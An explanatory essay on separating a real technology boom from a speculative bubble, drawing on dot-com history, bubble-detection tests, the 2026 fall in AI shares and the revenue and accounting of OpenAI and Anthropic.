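# How to tell a real technology boom from a speculative mania, applied to AI in the 2020s

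## Booms, bubbles and forecasts of AGI

The internet of the late 1990s was a real and lasting technology, but shares in internet companies still collapsed. The Nasdaq Composite, the US share index most closely associated with technology companies, closed at a record 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114.11. Over the same period the Dow Jones industrial average lost 27% and the broader S&P 500 lost 44%, according to BenefitsPRO's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013). Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses internet bubble peak to set new record* (2015) reported that the Nasdaq's next record close came in April 2015, fifteen years after the peak.

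Internet use kept growing throughout the collapse. US shoppers spent $44 billion online in 2002, 29% more than the year before, while total retail sales grew 2%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats*. The bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) shows that online sales rose from 0.8% of US retail at the start of 2000 to 1.5% at the end of 2002. The bureau put the share at 17.1% for the second quarter of 2026. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, estimated in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) that about 6 billion people, three-quarters of the world's population, were online in 2025. An investor who predicted all of this in early 2000 and bought internet shares because of it could still have lost nearly everything.

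Companies and investors have put very large sums into artificial intelligence since about 2020, and people arguing over that spending repeat the confusion between whether a technology works and whether its share prices are sound. Some call AI a bubble when they mean that it does not work, while others find that it works and conclude that the share prices must be sound. Both groups then draw conclusions about whether and how soon we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

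### What a bubble is

A bubble is a period when an asset's price stands well above what its future earnings can justify. Economists write the idea as an identity:

price = fundamental value + bubble component

The fundamental value is what the asset's future payments to its owner are worth today. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now could earn a return. So economists divide each expected payment by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of years until the payment and *r* is the yearly return investors require, and add up the results. The bubble component is the price minus the fundamental value.

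*Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) shows how a share's price can exceed its fundamental value, which is the discounted sum of its expected dividends. A share is worth next year's expected dividend plus next year's expected price, both discounted by one year. Next year's price depends in the same way on the year after. Repeating this step turns today's price into a series of discounted dividends plus the discounted price at some distant date. If that discounted price shrinks to zero as the date moves further into the future, the share's price today equals its fundamental value. If it does not, buyers are paying partly for the chance to sell at a higher price.

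Buyers will keep accepting such a price only if the bubble component grows at the rate *r* on average. Suppose investors require 8% a year and give the bubble a 90% chance of surviving each year. In the years when it survives, it must grow by 20% (1.08 ÷ 0.9 = 1.2) to make up for the risk that it bursts. In theory, then, a bubble that everyone recognises can still attract buyers, but the more likely a crash is, the faster the bubble must grow while it lasts.

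Unlike the everyday meaning of "bubble", this definition does not require a crash. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of the research, finds that the most common definition is a deviation of price from the present value of expected cash flows, but some researchers define bubbles by the behaviour of the price alone. Goldfarb and Kirsch use both ideas in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), a history of speculation in new technologies. They call any large rise and fall a "boom and bust episode" and reserve "bubble" for episodes in which a recognisable story drew in many novice investors.

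Goldfarb and Kirsch reason that a foolish purchase and a sensible bet that fails look alike afterwards. A share in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio company of its day, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. They note that buyers in 1929 may have been fools, or may simply have overestimated the future earnings of a real business.

A substantive boom is rapid growth in investment based on a technology that is improving and that people use and pay for. Investors may still overpay, so a substantive boom can also be a bubble, as it was in the late 1990s. The evidence for a substantive boom is in fundamentals, which are measurable facts about a technology or business, such as revenue, use, capability and cost, but not asset prices or expectations. Analysts estimate fundamental value by combining fundamentals with a forecast, and for a new technology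 the estimate depends mostly on the forecast.

### Why the fundamental value of a new technology is hard to know

Laboratory experimenters can fix an asset's fundamental value in advance. Brunnermeier describes an experiment by Smith, Suchanek and Williams in which people traded an asset that paid a random dividend in each of 15 periods. All the traders knew the odds, so they could work out that the asset was worth 15 average dividends at the start and one fewer after each period. Prices still rose at first. The experimenters could measure the bubble component by subtracting the fundamental value from the price.

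Nobody could do that subtraction for eToys, an online toy shop. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. eToys had sold $30 million of goods in all of 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us sold in a day, and it was deliberately losing money to attract customers. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, claimed that revenue was growing 40% a month, which would multiply monthly revenue by 57 in a year. Investors could defend almost any valuation by assuming that this pace would last and profits would follow. No one had built a large online toy shop before, so they had no record from which to judge that assumption. eToys closed in March 2001 with its shares at nine cents. Goldfarb and Kirsch think the value of such companies was unknowable at the time, which is a stronger claim than that investors failed to do enough research.

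Small differences in expected growth also make large differences in value. If investors require an 8% return, a share that will pay $1 next year, with payments that then grow at a steady rate *g* for ever, is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − *g*) dollars: $20 if growth is 3%, $33 if it is 5%, and $100 if it is 7%. If 3% and 7% are equally likely, the share is worth the average of $20 and $100, or $60, nearly double its value if growth were certain to be 5%. If growth then turns out to be 3%, the price falls by two-thirds, even though nobody overpaid. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) describes this effect as one way in which uncertainty produces high valuations among fully rational investors.

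*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) proposes another way that rational investors could produce a boom and bust. In its model, firms first try a new technology on a small scale, and investors learn how productive it is. Good news raises expected profits, and share prices climb. As adoption across the whole economy becomes likely, however, the technology's risks start to affect everyone's wealth. Investors can no longer diversify away those risks, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. They cannot predict the resulting peak, even though it is obvious in hindsight.

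Gutierrez and Ready reran the model and found that prices fall only when the date of the adoption decision is fixed in advance. When adoption can happen at any time, prices in the standard version of the model rise steadily. They also found that Nasdaq companies' profitability fell along with their prices in the dot-com crash, but in the model it is still rising when prices fall. This is a serious objection to the mechanism, though not to Pástor and Veronesi's simpler point that historians pick out the technologies that succeeded, whereas investors at the time did not know which ones would.

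Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that an analyst who finds a price far above an estimated value cannot tell from the gap alone whether the price is too high or the estimate left out real opportunities for growth. Statistical tests for explosive price rises do not settle the question either.

### Three questions that public argument merges

It helps to ask separately whether a technology is improving, whether investors are overpaying for it, and whether AGI is near. Engineers and customers can judge improvement by measuring what the technology does and what it costs. Whether investors are overpaying also depends on the price they pay, so the same technology can be a good investment one year and a ruinous one the next.

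Insulin was a great advance without overpayment. It transformed the treatment of diabetic children, and Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. Beanie Babies are an example of overpayment without any advance. These plush toys sold for as much as $5,000 in 1998 and now mostly sell for about $10.

Electric arc lighting is more instructive, because the same invention was financed differently in two places. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps in April 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company through personal connections, and they mostly held their shares for the income. In London, the public could buy shares in the British company that used Brush's system. Traders there settled their accounts only once a fortnight, and in the meantime could buy shares they could not afford. A bubble in electrical companies formed in the spring of 1882,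 and in mid-May the Anglo-American Brush company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days. The lamps were no worse in London, and Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to who could buy the shares and on what terms, though they warn against resting a theory on one comparison. Britain also granted lighting companies local monopolies, which gave investors there a separate story about why the companies would profit.

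A single verdict on whether investors are overpaying for AI would be wrong about some part of the industry. Wang and Chen examine chips, data centres, model developers and applications separately. As of May 2026, they found that the largest suppliers of AI infrastructure had solid earnings to support them, but saw signs of a bubble among highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

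Whether AGI is near depends on how far present systems are from a particular level of ability. A technology can improve for decades and earn good profits without reaching that level. The arrival of AGI would not prove that investors had paid a fair price, since competition could pass most of the gains to customers or to companies that do not yet exist. The one practical link between share prices and progress toward AGI is funding, because a collapse in prices would leave AI developers with less to spend on research and computing.

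A forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive is called a timeline, and a short timeline puts the date within about a decade. Some forecasters give a single year, and others give a probability for each year. They also define the milestone differently, so two timelines that seem to conflict may be about different events. Many timelines shortened after 2020, as language models gained abilities sooner than most forecasters had expected.

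Critics have several reasons to suspect hype. Some of the best-known forecasts that AGI will arrive soon come from the heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and these companies raise money on the promise of what their models will become. Leading AI researchers made similarly confident forecasts in the 1960s and were wrong. Forecasters also face few consequences for an error that will take ten years to become apparent. These are good reasons to check a forecast against independent evidence, but they do not show that it is false.

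### Five episodes

AI became a research field in 1956, and governments funded ambitious work on it through the 1960s. Funders in the United States and Britain cut their support in the first half of the 1970s. A second AI boom began around 1980, when companies started to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987, and AI funding stayed weak into the early 1990s. The dot-com and telecoms boom ran from about 1995 to March 2000. Shares then fell until October 2002 and many internet and telecoms companies went bankrupt, while use of the internet kept growing. Cryptocurrency began with Bitcoin in 2009. Bitcoin's price peaked in late 2017 and again in November 2021. Each time it lost more than two-thirds of its value and later rose to new records. The latest AI boom began in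 about 2020 and accelerated after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. US technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, and it is not yet clear how the boom will turn out.

### What makes an indicator useful

Most of the usual indicators for judging a boom while it lasts are weak. A useful indicator should differ between real booms and manias. Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate this with racehorses. Knowing that every Triple Crown winner ate plenty of oats proves nothing until someone checks what the losers ate. Studies of famous bubbles have the same defect, so Goldfarb and Kirsch collected 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, including some, such as the laser and polyester, that never had a boom and bust. They then tested their conclusions on 30 later technologies. Rapid growth in investment is a poor indicator because it occurs in both sound booms and manias.

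The indicator also has to be observable before the outcome. The bankruptcy of eToys showed that its shares had been overvalued, but too late to help anyone who still held them. Hindsight also affects which comparisons people choose, though less visibly. When they compare AI to the internet or to tulips, they already know that the internet succeeded and that tulip prices crashed.

The last requirement is that the indicator be hard to fake. A company can fake one without lying. eToys had real revenue from real customers, but it generated that revenue by selling toys at a loss and using investors' capital to cover the difference. Dot-com investors also counted "eyeballs", meaning visitors to a website, which cost even less to attract. In February 2000, investors valued a Yahoo! customer at three times as much as an Amazon customer, based on little more than guesses about future advertising.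 It is much harder to fake customers who come back and who use their own earnings to pay a price that covers the full cost.

These requirements conflict. A decade of profits is hard to fake and separates good businesses from bad ones, but it takes a decade to collect, whereas press attention and visitor counts are available immediately and easy to produce. Wang and Chen suggest looking for several signs together. If a price stays far above estimated value while sales remain weak and investors are extremely enthusiastic, they would consider the combination stronger evidence of a bubble than any one of those facts alone.

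## What market prices can and cannot reveal

Share prices are the quickest indicator to check because stock exchanges publish them every trading day, and most claims that AI is a bubble start from how far AI shares have risen. The economist Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices, doubts that a steep rise reveals much. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he has argued that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline.

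### What happened after past run-ups

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested Fama's claim on US share returns from 1926 to 2014. They sorted companies into 48 industries and looked for every time an industry of at least ten companies had returned 100% or more over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups and counted a crash if the industry's shares then fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

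Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed. In an ordinary two-year period, the chance of a crash was 14%. That chance rose steeply with the size of the run-up. It rose somewhat less steeply for shares in other countries, where the ordinary chance was 24%.

| Two-year run-up of at least | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
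| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Even so, someone who bought all 40 US industries as soon as they qualified would have roughly broken even over two years. The 21 that crashed lost 42% on average, and the other 19 gained 46%. The US market also earned about nothing over the same periods, which is why Greenwood and colleagues think Fama is mostly right about average returns. The run-ups look a little worse when compared with Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government, which did about 10 percentage points better than the 40 industries. In ordinary times, the average industry beat Treasury bills by 21 points over two years. With only 40 cases, though, a 10-point shortfall could easily be chance.

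The computer software industry's price run-up qualified in August 1978, and the industry returned a further 128% over the next two years. Another run-up qualified in March 1999. Prices rose another 59% to their peak eleven months later, but by March 2001 they were 36% below their March 1999 level. In the 21 run-ups that ended in crashes, prices on average rose a further 30% and peaked six months after the run-up qualified. An investor who bet against these industries as soon as their run-ups qualified might have run out of money before the crash.

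The 40 run-ups include fewer than 40 independent cases, since four belong to the dot-com boom and four to the boom that ended in 1929. The 80% crash rate in the last row is based on only 15 US run-ups that reached 150%, 12 of which crashed.

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for other warning signs that investors could have seen at the time. Run-ups that ended in a crash more often had rising volatility, many companies issuing new shares, gains that sped up towards the end, and the largest gains among the newest companies than those that did not. Heavy trading was equally common in both groups. Fast-growing revenue may show that a business is real, but in the US data it did not distinguish the industries whose shares would hold their value.

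### Fama's objection

An analyst who says that returns after a run-up were too low needs a model of how much investors should earn for bearing each kind of risk. Wang and Chen restate Fama's point that every such test therefore examines both whether investors priced the shares correctly and whether the model is right. Suppose an industry earns 4% a year after a run-up, and the model gives 8% as the fair return. Investors may have paid too much, or the shares may have been less risky than the model assumes, so that 4% was all investors required.

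The objection gets harder to sustain as the shortfall grows. After US run-ups of at least 150%, the industries returned on average 17% less than Treasury bills over the next year and 28% less over two years. If those were fair returns, investors knowingly held some of the most volatile shares in the market while expecting to earn less than they would by lending to the government, which is difficult to believe. But these averages come from the same 15 run-ups, and the two-year figure is too imprecise to rule out no shortfall at all.

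### Tests for explosive prices

Some economists avoid the question of fair returns by looking only at the shape of the price path. As Brunnermeier's argument showed, a bubble component has to keep growing at the return investors require. Once it makes up most of the price, the price should gain more dollars per day the higher it gets. Tests for explosive prices look for that pattern with an equation such as

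xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + error

Here xₜ is the price on day *t*, xₜ₋₁ is the price the day before, and μ is a constant. Researchers also include recent price changes. If δ equals 1, the price is a random walk, and its past movements give no reason to expect acceleration. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive. With δ at 1.01 and μ at zero, a $100 share is expected to gain $1 the next day, and a $200 share is expected to gain $2. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) statistic measures how far the estimate of δ is above 1, relative to the estimate's uncertainty.

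A single estimate for the whole period can miss a boom that fills only a small part of it. In the SADF test, the researcher therefore computes the ADF statistic for an initial stretch of prices, then recomputes it after adding each later observation, keeping the same starting date. The test result is the largest value found (the S stands for supremum). The researcher runs the same procedure on many simulated random walks. If the real result is higher than 90% or 95% of the simulated ones, a random walk is an unlikely explanation. The boom begins when the statistic first rises above its threshold and ends when it drops back.

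A generalised version, the GSADF test, varies the start date as well as the end date. This helps when the data contain more than one boom, because an early crash can pull down the estimate of δ and hide a later boom. The econometrician Peter Phillips and his colleagues developed both tests.

The basic versions of these tests assume that the typical size of price swings stays constant, which is untrue of AI shares. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) built a test related to SADF that allows for changing volatility and applied it to twelve large technology and chip companies. For 2022 to 2026, the older test classed 11 of the 12 as explosive, while the new one classed six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. At their threshold, the new test would wrongly flag about one random walk in ten, so one false alarm among twelve shares would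 be unsurprising. Six is well above that, but chip shares tend to move together, so they are not really independent evidence.

TSMC's explosive episode began in September 2025 and those of Alphabet and Micron in October 2025. All three were still under way when the data ended in 2026. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's from November 2023 to September 2024 in their main results but from January to August 2024 in an earlier chart, so the dates are accurate to within a couple of months at best. They found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. When they ran the test on older data, it detected a Nasdaq boom from April 1995 to September 2000.

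That first date shows the risk of trading on the test. The Nasdaq was below 1,000 in April 1995 and bottomed at 1,114 in October 2002, so an investor who sold at the signal got a lower price than one who sold at the bottom of the crash.

The larger weakness is that Sarkar and Wells used only prices. If a company's profits are growing explosively, its share price can too, without any bubble. Nvidia's episode began after an earnings report that was much better than investors expected. Sarkar and Wells call the episodes they found bubbles, but "explosive episodes" would be safer until someone shows that expected earnings were not rising as fast as the price.

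### A bubble shape without irrational investors

Pástor and Veronesi's model of rational learning can produce the crash as well as the rise. The crash comes when investors start to demand a higher return, which can sharply reduce share prices. A share that will pay $1 next year, with payments growing 5% a year after that, is worth about $33 if investors require an 8% annual return and $20 if they require 10%. That 40% drop is large enough to count as a crash in *Bubbles for Fama*, even though the company's expected earnings have not changed.

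Greenwood and colleagues accept that high crash odds after a run-up do not by themselves show that markets were inefficient, since investors may respond sensibly to good news until disappointing news arrives. Their stronger evidence is that some facts available before the crash, such as share issues and rising volatility, helped to forecast low returns. At least five such characteristics still predicted returns after a correction for the number they had tried. Investors who were merely learning from news should already have taken those facts into account. A defender of rational markets could repeat Fama's objection that these facts are signs of changing risk, but would also have to explain why risk premiums would fall so low. Gutierrez and Ready's rerun of Pástor and Veronesi's model also makes its mechanism look fragile.

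The shape of the price path therefore cannot separate a mania from a market that was learning about something real.

### The conditions in which bubbles form

Goldfarb and Kirsch looked for causes outside the price chart. They compared the innovations in their collection of 58 that had a boom and bust with those that did not, and four factors stood out:

- great uncertainty about what the innovation will be worth
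- "pure plays", companies that do little except the new technology and whose shares the public can buy
- novice investors who are paying attention
- a technology that makes a good subject for a story

The factors work together. When a business has no track record, there is no evidence to contradict an attractive story about it. Novices are more likely than professionals to accept the story, and pure plays give them shares to buy, as electric lighting companies did in London in 1882.

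AI in 2026 fits most of this easily. Nobody knows which companies will end up with the profits, and the prospect of machines that can do nearly all intellectual work makes an extremely compelling story. Pure plays arrived late, so for most of the boom an investor who wanted to own a frontier lab had to buy shares in one of its suppliers or in a large company with many other businesses. That changed as specialists went public, including the data-centre operator CoreWeave in 2025 and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in November 2026. Novice investors are the hardest of the four to assess. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy these shares, but large institutions own much of the market, and counting the novices would require account-level data.

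AI is a strong candidate for a boom and bust on these factors, but they are nearly useless for predicting whether AI will work. Goldfarb and Kirsch chose them to explain what happened to share prices, and several of the technologies with the most spectacular busts, such as radio, were technical triumphs. Only uncertainty has much to do with technical failure, and it also covers commercial questions, such as whether competitors will drive down the price of a working product. It is also hard to judge fairly how good a story was, or how uncertain people were, once the outcome is known. Goldfarb and Kirsch checked their conclusions on 30 later technologies, which reduces that problem but does not remove it.

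### The fall in AI shares in 2026

AI shares rose strongly in early 2026 but began falling after June, and some had halved by late November, according to *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The worst days came at the end of October. Lang and Uberti reported in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (2026) that Alphabet fell 13% in a day and Intel 29%, the worst day on record for each company.

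Investors sold in both cases because demand for AI was hurting another part of the business, which does not suggest that they were losing faith in the technology. Growth in Google's search advertising had slowed, partly because people were using the company's own AI search mode. Intel expected weak sales of personal computers because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. Lang and Uberti also mention Amazon's plunging free cash flow, the money left after investment, which is a more direct reason to worry about whether AI spending will pay off.

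*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) compared these falls with those in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. For technology companies that were prominent in 2000 and still exist, Mackintosh measured how far each had fallen from its high by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026.

| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
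| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall is 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. The S&P 500 had lost almost 15% by the end of 2000 and was down 12% in November 2026, and in both years investors moved money into safer industries. Mackintosh concludes that it would be hard to call only one of the two years a burst bubble from these figures alone.

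That is a fair comparison of prices, within limits. Seven companies are a small sample, and he could only choose survivors, which excludes online shops like eToys. The dot-com crash was also far from over at the end of 2000. A recession and another deep fall in prices followed in 2001, whereas the US economy was still holding up in November 2026. The table supports the opposite conclusion about technology, because all seven companies lost more than a third of their value in 2000 and were still in business 26 years later.

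Some of the 2026 falls also followed very fast rises. *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, summarised two examples from the *Wall Street Journal*. Micron's shares almost quadrupled in three months, then lost more than half their value. CoreWeave's more than quadrupled after its flotation, then fell back to the offer price, so anyone who bought at the peak had lost over three-quarters of their investment.

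Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), for a total of about $93.5 billion. The lower figure of $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) leaves out the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Either sum is a record for an IPO. Heavy share issuance was one of the warning signs in *Bubbles for Fama*, but that paper measured the proportion of companies in an industry that issued shares, which a single sale hardly changes, however large.

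Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). On 24 November the shares fell to $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They had recovered to $91.88 by 4 December, when they rose 11% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

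Anthropic's shares fell 32% in four trading days, from the first trade to the low on 24 November. Its revenue was growing quickly, and its models did not get worse during those days. Small changes in expected growth or in the return investors require can move a young company's price this far.

### What a crash would show

If AI shares fall much further, it may be because investors expect smaller profits, or because they require a higher return, perhaps because interest rates have risen. Smaller expected profits could mean that AI has disappointed its users. They could also mean that several companies now sell equally good models and have to compete on price, in which case customers get more for their money even though shareholders earn less.

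A crash would be fair evidence that many people had paid too much, at least by the standards of later buyers. It would not prove that they had been foolish. A crash could also slow the technology down by cutting off funding, but that slowdown would be no reason to think the technology was poor to begin with.

The news that sets off a fall in share prices is more informative than the size of the fall. If shares dropped because customers cancelled contracts after finding that AI could not do the work, or because new models were no better than old ones, that would count against the technology. But customers' spending and models' performance can be measured directly, whether or not prices have moved. A recovery in prices needs the same checking, since Anthropic's 11% gain on 4 December is no better evidence about Claude than the fall before it.

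## Revenue and where the money comes from

In autumn 2026, investors put $11 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That valuation applies the price they paid for less than 1% of the company to all of it. Customers paid OpenAI about $10 billion in the three months to September. The investors were relying on a forecast, so the customers' spending on something they could already use is better evidence about the technology.

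Customers can also cancel, so revenue that grows for several years suggests that people keep finding the product worth its price. It doesn't show whether the shares are a good buy, since Greenwood and colleagues found that fast-growing revenue did not distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Revenue figures can also mislead, because companies have some freedom in how they count sales, and a supplier's revenue can include money that its customers received from investors.

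### Run rates and bookings

Most revenue figures that AI companies publicise are run rates. A company that earns $4 billion in a month has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it earned only half that over the past year. Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI companies' financial figures, distinguishes run rate from annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. It thinks the two are similar for most AI companies, but warns against treating any single reported figure as completely reliable.

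A run rate depends on the period used to calculate it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, notes that companies may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even one day. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the method as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage from recent data. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the run rate of ChatGPT's advertising business at $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Cyber Monday is a once-a-year shopping day, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to annual revenue.

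Recognised revenue is what accounting rules allow a company to record for goods and services it has already delivered. OpenAI's was about $22 billion for the first nine months of 2026, based on the quarterly figures and growth rates in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI ended that period with a run rate of roughly $50 billion. The two figures are consistent, because a run rate exceeds recognised revenue whenever a company is growing, and the gap closes only if growth stops.

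Companies also differ in how they record sales made through a partner. Suppose a business buys $100 of AI use through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Under gross booking, the AI developer records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20. Under net booking, it records revenue of $80. Its profit is the same either way, but gross booking makes its revenue look 25% larger and any loss look smaller as a share of revenue. Anthropic books such sales gross and OpenAI books them net, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), so some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from accounting. The online travel agent Priceline also used gross booking in the 1990s, counting the full price of an airline ticket as revenue though most of it went to the airline.

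### Revenue bought with investors' money

Like eToys, many dot-com companies sold at a discount or gave their products away, hoping to "get big fast" and raise prices later. The online pet shop Pets.com had $619,000 in revenue in the months up to September 1999 and spent $11.8 million on advertising, about $19 for every dollar of sales. It went public in February 2000 and closed that November.

Internet start-ups' spending on advertising was revenue for other companies. Start-ups bought at least 12 of the 61 advertisements in the January 2000 Super Bowl, at around $2 million each, but only three a year later. Television networks could absorb the loss, unlike internet companies that depended on advertising. Yahoo!, which sold much of its advertising to other start-ups, saw its revenue fall from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001, even though internet use kept growing. Some start-ups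 also swapped advertising space with each other and recorded the trades as revenue, though no cash changed hands.

Many of Yahoo!'s advertisers were spending money from the same few venture capital funds and stock-market investors, so when those investors stopped paying, the advertisers cut back at the same time. Yahoo!'s revenue had looked safe because it came from so many advertisers, but the number of customers is a poor guide to how secure revenue is unless their money comes from different sources.

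A surprising number of dot-com companies lasted, although most accounts of the crash concentrate on failures like these. In *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2007) studied start-ups that had sought money from one American venture capital firm and found that 48% survived for at least five years, a rate about as good as in other new industries. Many of the survivors were small businesses that served a narrow market and never had the money to grow fast. Amazon did try to grow fast, and it also survived. It lost $720 million on $1.64 billion of revenue in 1999 and made its first full-year profit in 2003. An investor could not have used heavy losses in 1999 to tell whether Amazon or Pets.com would last, though comparing the losses with sales would have helped.

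### When a supplier finances its customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, a chipmaker might buy $100 million of shares in a start-up, which then spends all of that money on chips that cost the chipmaker $40 million to make.

| Chipmaker's accounts | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cash paid for the start-up's shares | −$100 million |
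| Cash received for chips | +$100 million |
| Cash spent on making the chips | −$40 million |
| **Change in cash** | **−$40 million** |
| Reported revenue | +$100 million |
| Reported profit | +$60 million |

The chipmaker reports a profit of $60 million but has $40 million less cash. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares, which it records as worth $100 million. If the start-up finds paying customers, the shares may end up worth more than that. If it fails, the chipmaker writes off the $100 million, and its $60 million profit becomes a $40 million loss. In the meantime, if investors value the chipmaker at ten times its sales, the extra revenue could add $1 billion to its market value.

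None of this is fraudulent, and it can be sensible. Car makers lend to car buyers, and a chipmaker may understand a start-up's prospects better than a bank does. But the chipmaker's revenue is no longer evidence that anyone else wanted the chips.

Lucent and Nortel, the leading North American makers of telecoms equipment, lent heavily to the new phone and internet carriers of the late 1990s. By 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing and Nortel about $3 billion. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which connected office buildings to the phone network by radio. Winstar had too few subscribers to pay its debts. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost both the customer and the loan. Across the industry, bondholders of failed companies recovered just over 20% of their investment.

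### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best companies for testing whether people will pay for AI, because they have almost no other business. Two Epoch AI staff members, You and Bye, added together the two companies' revenue run rates.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since previous date, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
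| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

Combining the two removes the effect of customers switching between them. You and Bye think hardly any company of this size has ever grown so fast, but they caution that growth may have slowed during 2026. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, which is still faster than in 2025. The dates and amounts behind these calculations are uncertain because many come from leaks.

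Anthropic's IPO filing provides firmer evidence. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, consistent with You and Bye's figure of $65 billion for the end of July. The table below compares Anthropic's quarters with OpenAI's. The first-quarter figures are calculated from the published totals and growth rates. An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. OpenAI's is adjusted to leave out some costs.

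| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | $5.7bn | not reported |
| Second | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | $6.7bn | −$10.1bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn |

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Price reductions and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it does not expect comparable growth and cannot promise any.

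Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It spent $5 billion on these short-term deals, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, it had an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The donation charge has little to do with whether selling AI is profitable, but share-based pay is a real cost to existing shareholders, so the adjusted figure somewhat overstates profit.

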